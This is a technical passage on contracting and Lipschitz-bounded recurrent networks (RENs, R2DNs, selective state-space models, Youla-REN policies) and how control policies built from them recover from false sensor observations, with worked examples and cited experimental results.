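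The network still contracts when its parameters are large, but it can forget perturbations more slowly. If gradient descent moves C₁ and B̃₁ from 1 to 10, E rises to 101.5 and the largest slope to 0.995. The half-life of a perturbation can then rise from about 3 steps to as many as 140. The R2DN formula above does not guarantee a specific contraction rate, but replacing H₂₂ with H₂₂/λ² in the formula for E does, as it does for the REN. With λ = 0.9, the same large parameters give a slope of at most 0.89.

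The other constants for the recovery calculation are easy to read off an R2DN, because φ never magnifies a difference:

L ≤ ‖B₂‖ + ‖B₁‖‖D₁₂‖,  c_h ≤ ‖C₂‖ + ‖D₂₁‖‖C₁‖.

In the example, L is at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. If the action equals h, lasting perturbations of up to ε = 0.1 move it by no more than 1.4 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.7, and the deviation falls below 0.01 within 20 clean steps. For a REN, the implicit layer can magnify differences, so ‖B₁‖‖D₁₂‖ must be multiplied by twice the largest entry of Λ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ.

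### What a smaller γ costs: the F-16 test

Revay and colleagues measured this trade-off on vibration data from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker on a wing excited the aircraft on the ground while three accelerometers recorded the response. The networks had to predict the recordings from the excitation. The data consist of seven experiments of 73,728 samples each, four for training and three for testing. Each network had about 118,000 parameters. The simple recurrent network had 340 neurons, the LSTM had 170, and the RENs had 75 state components and 150 neurons.

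The researchers then used gradient ascent to search for the pair of inputs that produced the largest change in output relative to the change in input. The search may miss the worst pair, so its result is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, while the prescribed γ is an upper bound. Error below is relative to the size of the recorded signal.

| Prescribed γ | Worst sensitivity found, acyclic REN | Error, acyclic REN | Worst sensitivity found, full REN | Error, full REN |
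|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% | 9.1 | 30.3% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% | 17.1 | 26.8% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 21.8% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% | 44.6 | 19.9% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% | 57.9 | 19.3% |
| None (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% | 85.3 | 16.8% |

Reducing sensitivity adds little error at first. Prescribing γ = 60 halves the worst sensitivity of the acyclic REN and raises its error by 2.3 percentage points. Lowering γ from 20 to 10 also halves the sensitivity but raises the error by 4.3 points. Up to γ = 40, the worst sensitivity found by search was within about 15% of the guaranteed bound, so the bound is close to the true value.

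The REN constrained only to contract was about a tenth as sensitive as the simple recurrent network, and its error was slightly below the LSTM's. In a separate test with one small adversarial input, the two unconstrained networks magnified the perturbation 980 and 290 times, compared with 37 and 8.6 times for two RENs with a prescribed γ.

The test also gives the best evidence that D₁₁ is useful. An earlier contracting network from the same group, which lacks that term, had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the acyclic REN. The acyclic REN had a lower error than the version with loops among its neurons in every row of the table, though the researchers don't consider the difference significant.

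These are again prediction errors rather than rewards, and nobody measured recovery times.

### Speed and accuracy of R2DN

Barbara and colleagues compared contracting R2DNs with acyclic RENs of similar size on one GPU. In the image tasks, the networks receive a picture one pixel at a time. The times below are for a single step.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibration | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 times |
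| Estimating the state of a reaction–diffusion process | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 times |
| Controlling a linear system | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 times |
| MNIST digits, pixels in shuffled order | 287 µs | 10.5 µs | 27.3 times |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 153 µs | 10.5 µs | 14.5 times |

The REN is slow here because it computes its neurons one after another, while a GPU is fast only when it can do many things at once. The RENs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had 152 and 78 neurons, and both took a little under 2 microseconds per neuron. The F-16 and reaction–diffusion figures are consistent with the same time per neuron if those networks had the 150 and 200 neurons of the original REN experiments. The speedup therefore depends largely on the REN's neuron count, and with 20 neurons it would probably shrink to about threefold. A CPU also handles this sequential computation much better than a GPU does.

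The difference may not matter for a deployed policy, since even 767 microseconds is less than a tenth of the time available to a controller that acts 100 times per second. It matters a great deal in training, because each update runs the network over long sequences. One pass over 1,024 steps of F-16 data takes about 0.29 seconds with the REN and 0.013 seconds with the R2DN.

The R2DN was slightly less accurate than the REN on the F-16 data and CIFAR-10, but better at estimating the state of the reaction–diffusion process. On the other tasks the two were about equal. In another experiment, where both kinds of network learned a wavy function of one state variable and one input, computing time rose steeply with accuracy for the REN but hardly at all for the R2DN. One reason is that a REN with k neurons needs parameters in proportion to k², while an R2DN that spreads its k neurons over ten layers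 needs about a tenth as many.

### Which network, and which guarantee

An acyclic REN is the sensible first choice for a small policy that runs on an ordinary processor. The published F-16 results for a prescribed γ also use this version, and they give no reason to switch to a full REN, which needs an iterative solver. R2DN is better when training runs on a GPU over long sequences, or when the feedback path needs a particular structure, such as convolutions.

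R2DN is harder to justify when the builder needs a tight γ. Its γ-bounded version requires D₂₂ = 0, so the observation can reach the action directly only through φ. Barbara and colleagues warn that this may limit what the network can learn under a tight bound, and they tested only the version without a prescribed γ.

With any of these networks, the builder should choose the contraction rate first, because the recovery time can't be calculated from γ. If the largest deviation calculated after training is acceptable, contraction alone is enough. If it isn't, prescribing γ keeps every action within γε of its unperturbed value after a single false observation of size ε, but reduces accuracy, as the F-16 table illustrates.

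The initial parameter values also influence how long the network remembers. RobustNeuralNetworks.jl offers a random initialization that typically gives short memory and two others suited to long memory. A policy that must remember a cue for hundreds of steps should start with one of the long-memory initializations, because the gradient through a network that forgets quickly is tiny.

If the trained network is too large for its hardware, Shakib's method can shrink the hidden state of a REN without retraining. It projects h onto fewer dimensions and uses the learned P to choose the projection, which is another reason to save P along with the weights. The smaller network keeps the same λ and γ for any number of dimensions, but the method doesn't guarantee accuracy, so the smaller policy needs testing again.

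*Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper matrix inequalities as conditions for contraction in two classic types of recurrent network, and gives an explicit formula for the weights that satisfy them.

### A contracting network with a contracting inverse

The *bi-Lipschitz REN* adds a lower limit to the upper one. For two runs from the same hidden state,

μ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖a′ − a‖ ≤ ν‖x′ − x‖,

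so different observations always produce measurably different outputs. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, prove that such a network has an inverse that recovers the observations from the outputs, and that the inverse is itself a contracting REN. It follows that someone who doesn't know the original hidden state can start the inverse from a wrong one, and the resulting error fades.

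The leaky memory shows how a network can forget and still be invertible. If it outputs its updated value, a(t) = λh(t) + x(t), then every observation can be recovered from the sequence of outputs as x(t) = a(t) − λa(t−1), even though the memory gradually loses each one. For λ = 0.9, μ is about 0.53 and ν is 10.

Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with μ = 0.1 and ν = 5 on a simulated chain of four carts connected by springs and dampers. The network learned to predict the position of the last cart from the force on the first, and its inverse then reconstructed the force from noisy positions. This network, the one with K ≈ 3.03, had a slightly higher prediction error than an ordinary contracting REN. The reconstruction can amplify noise in the recorded positions by a factor of up to 1/μ, which is 10 here.

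In a policy, this could help an engineer identify a false sensor reading from stored outputs. It requires as many outputs as observations, so it suits a stage that processes observations better than the policy as a whole. It also rules out the defence, described earlier, of an input stage that blocks every change smaller than 0.5. Such a stage has μ = 0, so it can't be bi-Lipschitz, because a bi-Lipschitz network must respond to every perturbation, however small.

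## Using stable linear layers and combining stable networks

In a REN or an R2DN, the output of the neurons feeds back into the hidden state, so the contraction condition has to limit what the neurons do to a difference. A *state-space layer* has no such feedback. Its memory is linear, and its nonlinear part φ acts only on the output:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t),  y(t) = φ(C h(t) + D u(t)).

The input u is the observation or the output of the layer below. If two runs receive the same inputs, the term Bu(t) cancels from the difference between their hidden states, and each step multiplies that difference by A alone, so the steepness of φ doesn't affect contraction. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for a layer that also applies a nonlinear function to its input before the input reaches the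 memory. However, if a controller computes the input from the layer's own state, the nonlinearity is inside the feedback loop again and contraction needs a new condition.

### Eigenvalues and the length of memory

The layer contracts exactly when every eigenvalue of A lies inside the unit circle, meaning that its modulus (absolute value) is below 1. Many designs make A diagonal with complex entries, so the layer is a row of separate leaky memories. Then λ is the largest modulus and K = 1. A common formula for each entry is

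exp(−exp(μ) + iθ),

whose modulus, exp(−exp(μ)), is below 1 for every real μ. The formula guarantees contraction but no particular rate, because training can push μ as low as it likes. Multiplying every entry by 0.99 caps λ at 0.99.

The angle θ makes a stored value rotate as it shrinks. With a modulus of 0.999 and a rotation of a hundredth of a turn per step, a cue takes 693 steps to lose half its size, and its angle shows how long ago it arrived, up to a whole number of turns. Rotation can also make a network appear to have recovered from an error when it hasn't. If the action depends only on the real part, the error's effect on the action can pass through zero after 25 steps while 97.5% of the error remains in the hidden state.

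The initial eigenvalues strongly affect what a linear layer learns. Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate (2025), in *L2RU*, trained linear layers to imitate systems whose memory had a half-life of up to 138 steps. Layers initialized with eigenvalues near the unit circle reproduced the slow decay much better than randomly initialized ones, some of which ended up with very short memory.

### What stacking does to K

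A stack of contracting layers is contracting if each layer has limited sensitivity to its input. After a perturbation, the first layer recovers by itself. The second layer accumulates errors while the first is recovering, then receives correct inputs and recovers too. Later layers recover in the same way.

Suppose every layer is a leaky memory with λ = 0.9 that takes the state of the layer below as its input, and a fault leaves an error of 1 in the first layer. The table shows the error in the last layer. In the scaled version, each layer after the first multiplies its input by 1 − λ = 0.1, so that a constant input produces a state of the same size.

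| Layers | Peak error, unscaled | Clean steps until below 0.01 | Peak error, scaled | Clean steps until below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 44 | 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 88 | 0.39 | 63 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 132 | 0.29 | 78 |

With two or more layers, no finite K works for λ = 0.9, because the error contains a factor that grows with t. Any slower rate is valid, but K grows as the rate approaches 0.9. For two unscaled layers, K is about 7.6 at λ = 0.95 and about 37 at λ = 0.91. A claim that a ten-layer model contracts at the rate of its slowest layer is therefore incomplete unless it also states K.

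### When the input controls the gate

In a *selective* state-space model, the input also determines how much of the memory survives each step. The best-known example is Mamba. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write one of its memory cells as a weighted average,

h(t+1) = k(t)h(t) + (1 − k(t))c(t),  k(t) = exp(−rτ(t)).

Here r is a trained decay rate, and the layer computes the new content c and the timescale τ (Δ in the Mamba literature) from its current input. According to *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (2024), the layer treats the current input as transient when the timescale is small and favours it over the stored context when the timescale is large. *TIDES* (2026) makes the decay rate depend on the input instead, which has a similar effect on memory.

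Two runs with the same layer inputs have the same k(t), so after t steps their difference is the initial difference times the product of the k values. Having every k below 1 doesn't guarantee contraction, because the product doesn't approach zero if k approaches 1 fast enough. The layer contracts if k stays below some fixed number less than 1 for every input, which requires positive lower bounds on both r and τ. Mamba usually computes τ with the softplus function ln(1 + eᶻ), which has no positive lower bound.

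Humphries and Midgley trained two small models on stock-market order data, one with softplus and one with τ confined to the range from 0.001 to 0.1. In the second model, the smallest r was 0.912, so at τ = 0.001, λ = exp(−0.000912) ≈ 0.9991, which gives a half-life of 760 steps. The same cell has a half-life of only 7.6 steps when its inputs keep τ at 0.1. In the softplus model, the smallest timescale they could guarantee was about 10⁻²¹, which is too small to guarantee forgetting in practice.

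An input that controls the gate can do damage in both directions:

- **It can erase a correct memory.** With r = 1, a false observation that sets τ to 5 removes 99.3% of what the cell held. If τ can't exceed 0.1, one observation removes at most 9.5%, although ten in a row remove 63%.
- **It can preserve a false one.** A lasting fault can write a false value with a large τ and then hold it with small ones. Once correct observations return to the first layer, they alone determine its gates, so recovery is quick if they call for forgetting and slow if they call for holding.

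A builder therefore needs a lower limit on τ to guarantee recovery and an upper limit to protect stored information.

The gates in deeper layers depend on the outputs of the layers below, which stay wrong for a while after the fault has passed, so a false observation can make the second layer erase something several steps later. The network still contracts if k has an upper bound below 1 in every layer, c is bounded, and the gates have limited sensitivity to their inputs, because the gate errors then fade along with the errors in the layers below. In Mamba, a normalization step at the start of each block keeps c bounded whatever the observation is.

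Humphries and Midgley also prove a bound that needs no lower limit on τ. Suppose the perturbation changes the logarithm of τ by at most p and c by at most q at every step, and c never exceeds M in size. Then k changes by at most (eᵖ − 1)(1 − k), so a cell that hardly updates also hardly picks up any error. Two runs from the same start stay within

q + 2M(eᵖ − 1)

of each other for any length of sequence. For p = 0.1, q = 0 and M = 1 this is 0.21, and some inputs produce deviations close to 0.10. The bound limits the deviation but promises no recovery, because a cell with k near 1 keeps whatever error it has. It is also very loose for whole Mamba blocks, at least 300,000 times the largest effect that gradient attacks found.

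Low-precision arithmetic can remove the guarantee. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, which many GPUs use for speed, the slowest k of the bounded model rounds to exactly 1, so the memory update should run in 32-bit precision even if the rest of the policy doesn't.

A training penalty is a weaker alternative to fixed limits. With such a penalty, *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating* (Zubić and Scaramuzza, 2025) reduced violations of a stability condition at sampled points by about 92% with almost no loss of accuracy. The condition concerns the size of the state and the energy passing through it, so even a model that always met it might not forget perturbed observations.

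### A bound on the response or on its change

L2RU, the architecture of Massai and colleagues, is a stack of linear state-space layers with a prescribed *gain bound*. For a network that starts from a zero hidden state, the bound requires

‖a‖ ≤ γ‖x‖.

The gain bound compares the output with zero, whereas the Lipschitz bound used so far compares two outputs with each other. A network can satisfy the gain bound and never forget a perturbed observation. Suppose a policy's action is a(t) = m x(t), where m is a stored sign that starts at +1 and flips whenever an observation is below −3. The action always has the same size as the observation, so γ = 1, but one false observation of −4 reverses the sign of every later action.

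L2RU is safe from this failure because of its structure. Its parameterization has three parts:

- A formula turns free numbers into matrices A, B, C and D for each linear layer i, with a gain of at most γᵢ.
- The nonlinear function after each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most ζᵢ. The layer adds its input to the result, so its total gain is at most 1 + γᵢζᵢ.
- The final output matrix is divided by the product of these layer gains and by the norm of the input matrix, which brings the whole network to the prescribed γ.

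Massai and colleagues use a definition that covers only the size of the response, but the same γ also bounds ‖a′ − a‖ relative to ‖x′ − x‖. This is because the difference between two outputs of a linear layer is the layer's response to the difference between the inputs, and the nonlinear functions have Lipschitz limits. L2RU also contracts, since its formulas keep every eigenvalue inside the unit circle. Neither the bound nor contraction sets a recovery time, so the builder still has to cap the eigenvalues' magnitudes.

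One formula for the linear layers can produce essentially every square linear system within the gain limit, but it makes A dense. A second formula keeps A diagonal but misses some systems. *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* (Zakwan, Massai and colleagues, 2026) uses the second for controllers. On a two-tank benchmark, the diagonal version trained in 13 seconds instead of 83, with an error about a third higher. The cap on the eigenvalues is easy to impose on the diagonal version, because its gain proof requires only that the eigenvalues have moduli below 1.

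Multiplying layer gains can greatly overestimate the gain of the whole network. If one layer multiplies two signals by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the product of the gains is 100, although together the layers leave both signals unchanged. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by passing a matrix from each layer to the next that records which directions are sensitive. Its bound applies directly to differences between signals and holds for every value of the trainable parameters. Like any gain bound γ, it doesn't determine how quickly the network forgets a perturbation.

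### Combining networks in parallel, in series and in feedback

Two contracting networks that run side by side on the same observations form a contracting network. Its λ is at most the larger of the two λs, and its K is at most the larger of the two Ks. If one network feeds the other, the rule for stacked layers applies, and the networks can be of different kinds, such as an LSTM that feeds a REN.

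Feedback is harder because two contracting networks can form an unstable loop. For example, if two leaky memories with λ = 0.5 each add s times the other's state to their own, the pair has eigenvalues 0.5 + s and 0.5 − s. With s = 0.6, an equal error in both states grows by 10% per step. If one connection has the opposite sign, both eigenvalues have modulus √(0.25 + s²), which is about 0.78 for s = 0.6, so the pair contracts.

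Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, turn this use of opposite signs into a general construction. They start with several recurrent networks, or modules, that run in continuous time. Module i contracts when a matrix Pᵢ measures its distances. A matrix Gᵢⱼ carries the state of module j into module i, and training chooses free matrices X from which

Gᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ − Pᵢ⁻¹ Xⱼᵢᵀ Pⱼ.

(The paper writes L, B and M for G, X and P.) This makes PᵢGᵢⱼ the negative transpose of PⱼGⱼᵢ. When we add up the modules' squared distances and compute how fast the total changes, the terms from the connection i to j cancel those from j to i. The connections can therefore move an error between modules but can't increase the total. However strong the connections are, the assembly contracts at least as fast as its slowest module, so it can serve as a module in a larger assembly.

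Kozachkov and colleagues built the modules of their most accurate networks by drawing sparse random weight matrices and keeping those that passed a test. For ReLU neurons, the test replaces each weight with its absolute value and checks that the resulting linear system is stable. They then fixed those weights and trained the connections between modules, along with the input and output layers. Removing the constraint on the connections lowered accuracy on images of digits with shuffled pixels from 96.7% to 47.0%. The constraint therefore helped with these fixed modules, but the comparison doesn't show that contraction improves accuracy in general.

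The cancellation is exact only in continuous time, but a digital policy runs in discrete time steps. Consider two memories that each decay at rate 1, joined by connections of strength s and −s. Under Euler's method with step d, they remain stable only if d < 2/(1 + s²). With d = 0.1, the limit on s is about 4.4. Anyone using this construction should therefore check contraction again for the discrete update.

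The *small-gain theorem*, the general form of the argument behind R2DN, applies directly in discrete time. It requires the Lipschitz bounds of two networks in feedback to satisfy γ₁γ₂ < 1. Each leaky memory in the first example has a gain of s/(1 − 0.5) = 2s, so the theorem guarantees stability for s below 0.5. This is the exact limit when the signs are equal. The theorem does not account for signs, so it gives the same limit when they are opposite, although the pair is then stable for s up to 0.87.

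With gain bounds instead of Lipschitz bounds, the theorem limits only the size of the signals in the loop and doesn't guarantee that two runs converge. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues use this version to design a controller for simulated wheeled robots and report a gain of 18.573 for the robots. But in the robot model as printed, one pulse of velocity displaces the robot permanently, so no finite gain exists. For the guarantee to hold, an inner controller would have to return the robot to its target.

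### Contraction and parallel evaluation

Linear recurrences are easier to parallelize than ordinary recurrent networks because two successive updates, h → k₁h + b₁ and h → k₂h + b₂, combine into one update of the same form, h → k₂k₁h + k₂b₁ + b₂. A GPU can combine neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of pairs, and so on. This method, called a *parallel scan*, needs a number of rounds proportional to log T for a sequence of T steps.

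A nonlinear network doesn't allow this directly, but an algorithm called DEER makes it possible. DEER guesses all the hidden states at once, approximates each update by a linear one near the guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a scan, and repeats with the improved guess. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of repetitions depends on whether the network forgets. A wrong guess early in the sequence has little effect on later states if the network forgets, but in a chaotic network even a tiny early error makes the later states badly wrong.

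Their measure is the *largest Lyapunov exponent*, the average logarithmic rate at which nearby states separate. Contraction with rate λ keeps this exponent at or below ln λ, which is negative, for every input. If the network contracts strongly enough, the total time grows only as (log T)². With weaker contraction, errors in the guess may first grow by a factor that rises exponentially with T, so a negative exponent alone doesn't guarantee a speedup.

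The experiments show a sharp change where the exponent crosses zero. On one GPU, DEER was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones. DEER needed 30,000 repetitions for 30,000 steps of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, but 3 for an observer, a stable system that estimates the Lorenz state from partial measurements.

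Fast convergence of DEER does not prove that a system is contracting. Gonzalez and colleagues also tested a system that settles in either of two wells and expands differences in the region between them. DEER still converged quickly, because the system spends most of its time in the wells. As with the latch, small errors die out in such a system, but a large one can persist.

In reinforcement learning, the speedup applies mainly to training on recorded sequences. While the policy is acting, each observation depends on the previous action, so the steps must run in order. Memory can also be a limit because the basic version of DEER stores a matrix of derivatives for every step. For 256 state components and 1,024 steps, these matrices take about 270 megabytes per sequence in 32-bit precision.

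## Extending the guarantee from the network to the control loop

A policy can forget a false observation at once and still leave its environment in a state that never recovers. To show this, let x be the state of the environment, y the observation and u the action, as is usual in control theory, and take

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

Without any action, the state's deviation from zero grows by 20% per step. The policy observes y = x and applies u = −0.1y. It has no memory, so its recovery time is zero when later observations are held fixed, as in the earlier calculations. But in closed loop the state follows x(t+1) = 1.1x(t). If one observation is off by 0.1, the action is off by 0.01, and so is the next state. Later observations are accurate, but they measure the altered state, and the difference grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps it is about 1, ten times the original error.

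The policy u = −0.7y reacts seven times as strongly to the same false observation and shifts the next state by 0.07. But its loop factor is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so the error falls below 0.01 three steps later. The loop is stable for any gain between 0.2 and 2.2. A Lipschitz bound γ below 0.2 would therefore rule out every memoryless policy that stabilizes the loop, so a small γ doesn't always indicate safety.

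A network that does not forget perturbed observations on its own can also be harmless in a control loop. For example, the controller can keep the running sum from the first section, h(t+1) = h(t) + y(t), and apply u = −0.7y − 0.1h. The network alone has λ = 1, but in the loop x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.1h(t), and the pair (x, h) shrinks by a factor of about 0.77 per step in the long run. A false observation shifts the sum, which moves the environment, and correct observations of that movement then push the sum back. Engineers use such a sum, known as integral action, to cancel constant forces.

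Recovery thus requires the full state of the closed loop to contract, meaning the environment's state and the policy's hidden state together. Contraction of the network is neither sufficient nor necessary. If two of these combined states approach each other whenever both runs have the same disturbances, the recovery formulas apply with the loop's own K and λ, without assuming that the later observations are equal.

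### What small gain allows

The small-gain theorem, which requires γ₁γ₂ < 1, also applies to a policy in feedback with its environment. We can't use it directly in the example, because the uncontrolled environment magnifies differences without limit and so has no finite gain.

The usual remedy is to start from a known stabilizing controller and learn only a correction ũ, so that u = −0.7y + ũ. Roboticists call this *residual reinforcement learning*. With the stabilizing controller in place, the environment becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + ũ(t), which has a Lipschitz bound of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 from correction to observation. The theorem applies to any contracting correction with γ below 0.5.

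This condition is much stricter than necessary, again because the theorem does not account for signs. For corrections of the form ũ = −qy, the theorem requires q to be strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, but the loop is stable for q up to 1.5. The theorem even excludes q = 0.5, which makes the loop factor zero and removes any state error in a single step.

### A network that reacts only to surprises

Barbara and colleagues avoid much of this loss with a nonlinear version of the *Youla parameterization*, a classical description of all the controllers that stabilize a given linear system. Their policy computes each action in four steps:

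1. A base controller, which already stabilizes the environment, proposes an action.
2. An *observer*, a model of the environment that runs alongside it, predicts the observation. The observer receives the total action that the policy takes.
3. The policy subtracts the prediction from the actual observation. The difference is the *innovation*, or surprise.
4. A contracting network receives the surprises, along with any known signals such as a target path, and its output is added to the base action.

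When the network is a REN, they call the policy a Youla-REN.

The example shows why the network should receive surprises instead of observations. Let the observer be

x̂(t+1) = 1.2x̂(t) + u(t) + 0.7(y(t) − x̂(t)),

and let v be the error in the observation, so y = x + v. Subtracting this from the environment's equation gives the prediction error:

x(t+1) − x̂(t+1) = 0.5(x(t) − x̂(t)) − 0.7v(t).

The action cancels because it enters the environment and the observer in the same way. The network's output therefore does not affect the surprises it receives later, so there is no feedback path through the network that could become unstable. In this linear case, γ does not endanger stability however large training makes it, but it still determines how large the errors become.

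A false observation passes through the observer, the network and the controlled environment in turn, so, as in a stack of layers, the slowest component determines the loop's long-run recovery rate. If the observer and the controlled environment contract with λ = 0.5, forcing the network's λ below 0.5 would not speed up long-run recovery.

### What the theorems cover

Whether the cancellation still works depends on three things: nonlinear dynamics, partial observation, and the incremental requirement that the loop be contracting and Lipschitz. Barbara and colleagues prove that a contracting and Lipschitz network meets this requirement when the dynamics are nonlinear or the observation is partial, but not both. When both conditions hold and the incremental requirement is dropped, the loop has *finite-gain stability*, which bounds only the size of signals. When both hold and the requirement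 is kept, disturbances can destroy contraction.

| Environment | What the policy observes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of the state, with noise | The loop contracts and is Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | The full state, without noise | The loop contracts and is Lipschitz |
| Nonlinear | Part of the state, no disturbances or noise | Runs converge exponentially, after a transient caused by the observer's initial errors |
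| Nonlinear | Part of the state, with disturbances or noise | Runs converge to within a tube |

In the first two cases, the converse also holds. Any controller that makes the loop contracting and Lipschitz can be written in the Youla form with a contracting and Lipschitz network.

The result for a fully observed nonlinear environment assumes exact observations, so it covers the recovery from a perturbation but not the period while the perturbation lasts. The surprises are correct again from the second correct observation onwards, and the loop then contracts from whatever state the perturbation left it in.

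*Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) had already proved the result for the case without disturbances. The observer's error fades regardless of what the network does, so the network's inputs converge, and a contracting system with converging inputs also converges. The paper also gives an example in which a constant disturbance destroys contraction.

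The counterexample in the 2025 paper is the environment

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t),

with an observer that runs the same equation without the disturbance w. The base controller does nothing, and the network is the memoryless function u = min(2.5 − 5s, 0), where s is the surprise. (The original has a reference signal, set to zero here.) Because of the absolute value, the action no longer cancels from the prediction error, so the network influences its own input.

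With w = 2 at every step, this loop can rest at x ≈ −1.44. But if a single observation there is too low by 1, the state settles into a permanent cycle through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3, even though every later observation is correct. The loop behaves like the latch described earlier, although the network has no memory.

This observer ignores the observations. If it instead predicted each state from the previous observation, the surprise would equal the disturbance, the action would cancel out, and the loop would contract.

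### The weaker guarantee, and when it gives a recovery time

What remains in the hardest case is *d-tube contraction*. For two runs with the same known inputs and the same disturbances,

distance between the runs ≤ (a term for the initial states) × λᵗ + c × (largest disturbance so far).

The tube bound resembles the δISS bound, but it depends on the disturbances themselves rather than on the difference between the two runs' inputs. When two runs have identical disturbances, that difference is zero, but the tube bound still allows them to stay apart forever.

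If a sensor fault is the only disturbance, the second term vanishes once the fault ends, and the loop recovers exponentially. If the environment is always somewhat disturbed, the bound guarantees recovery in finite time only to within a tolerance wider than the tube.

The tube is narrow if the observer forgets quickly. Whatever the network does, the observer's error eventually stays within K√(γ² + 1)/(1 − λ) times the largest disturbance, where K, λ and γ are now the observer's constants. In the counterexample, the surprises can't exceed 4 in the long run, which is why the state cycles instead of growing without limit.

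A builder who needs full contraction in this case can limit the network's γ so that the loop between the network and the surprises meets the small-gain condition. This is usually less restrictive than requiring the same of the loop between the network and the observations, because a good observer already predicts most of the network's effect.

### The knowledge the construction requires

The guarantee requires four assumptions. The base controller must make the loop contracting and Lipschitz, the observer must be contracting and Lipschitz, the observer's model must exactly match the environment when there are no disturbances, and the functions involved must be smooth enough. An environment that is already contracting and Lipschitz needs no base controller.

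These requirements are hard to meet in reinforcement learning, which people often choose because they have no model of the system. A robot arm with known mechanics may meet them. A policy that acts on camera images would need either an observer that predicts images or a separate stage that reduces each image to a few physical quantities with bounded error. The theorem does not cover policies that choose between discrete actions, because it requires the network's output to change continuously with its input.

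The assumptions can also be hard to verify. For a nonlinear environment, the builder must prove that the base controller gives a contracting loop. This is itself a contraction problem, but the builder has to solve it only once, before training.

### Three tests of the Youla-REN

The first test uses a reward that does not encourage stability. The environment is nonlinear, with three state variables, of which the policy measures two with noise. The reward penalizes only the size of the action, and the penalty is heavy above a soft limit. Doing nothing therefore earns the highest reward, but without control the state diverges if it starts too far from the origin. Over ten random seeds, the Youla-REN learned to incur a much smaller penalty than the base controller and stayed within the soft limit most of the time, and the loop still remained stable.

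The second test is a well-known linear problem with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. Theory gives the optimal controller, called the LQG controller, but in this problem a tiny change can make it unstable. Barbara and colleagues compared the Youla-REN with a residual policy that used the same type of network and base controller. The only difference was that the residual network received the observations instead of the surprises.

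The Youla-REN converged smoothly to nearly the optimal cost. The residual policy never came close, and some of its versions were unstable during training. Others seemed stable over the training horizon but diverged when run for longer. This is the clearest evidence that a control loop can become unstable even when the network in it is a REN that forgets its inputs.

In the third test, the policy balances a pole on a cart using only measurements of the cart's position. The pole's mass ranges from 0.14 to 0.35, while the base controller assumes 0.2. A wrong mass makes the prediction error depend on the action again, so the researchers used a REN with a prescribed γ, chosen to satisfy the small-gain condition. They also filtered the network's input to permit large gains for fast signals and small gains for slow ones.

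They compared this Youla policy with a residual LSTM, which had no stability guarantee. For light poles the two behaved alike within the training horizon, but the LSTM diverged after it. The Youla policy was stable over the whole range of masses. Its cost was close to that of a time-invariant LQG controller that knew the true mass, and lower than that of an LQG controller designed for a mass of 0.2.

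Further runs removed one component at a time. Replacing the REN with a linear network, or removing the filter, raised costs. Performance fell most when the network received observations instead of surprises while keeping the small-gain guarantee. This is because, in the published settings, the guarantee allowed the Youla network about 230 times as much gain at every frequency as the residual network.

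Only the first of the three environments is nonlinear, and for that one the theory guarantees a tube rather than full contraction. The tests used random noise and modelling errors, not sensor faults, and the researchers did not report recovery times.

### Certifying the physical trajectory instead

Other methods aim to make the robot's physical state contract but leave the policy's memory out of the analysis. They look for a *contraction metric*, a version of the matrix P from the earlier proofs that may vary with the state.

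Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, train one network to produce the metric and another to choose the actions. Their method, CARL, first learns a model of the dynamics and uses it to train the metric. The policy then receives the reward

1/(1 + ΔᵀPΔ),

where Δ is the deviation from a reference path. The reward adds up over time, so the policy learns to keep the total error small instead of only satisfying the contraction condition at each moment.

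They prove that the optimal policy for this reward brings every run back to the reference path, provided that some contracting policy exists. This condition excludes many tasks, such as those where a wrong turn leads through a one-way door and no policy can return the run to the reference path. The proof also applies only to the exactly optimal policy, which training approximates.

The theorem that gives an exponential rate also limits the discount factor, the weight that reinforcement learning gives to each later reward relative to the one before. At the target rate of 0.5 per second and ten actions per second, the discount factor would have to be below about 0.105, but the experiments used 0.99. For that value the paper proves convergence but gives no rate, so the proof doesn't provide a recovery time.

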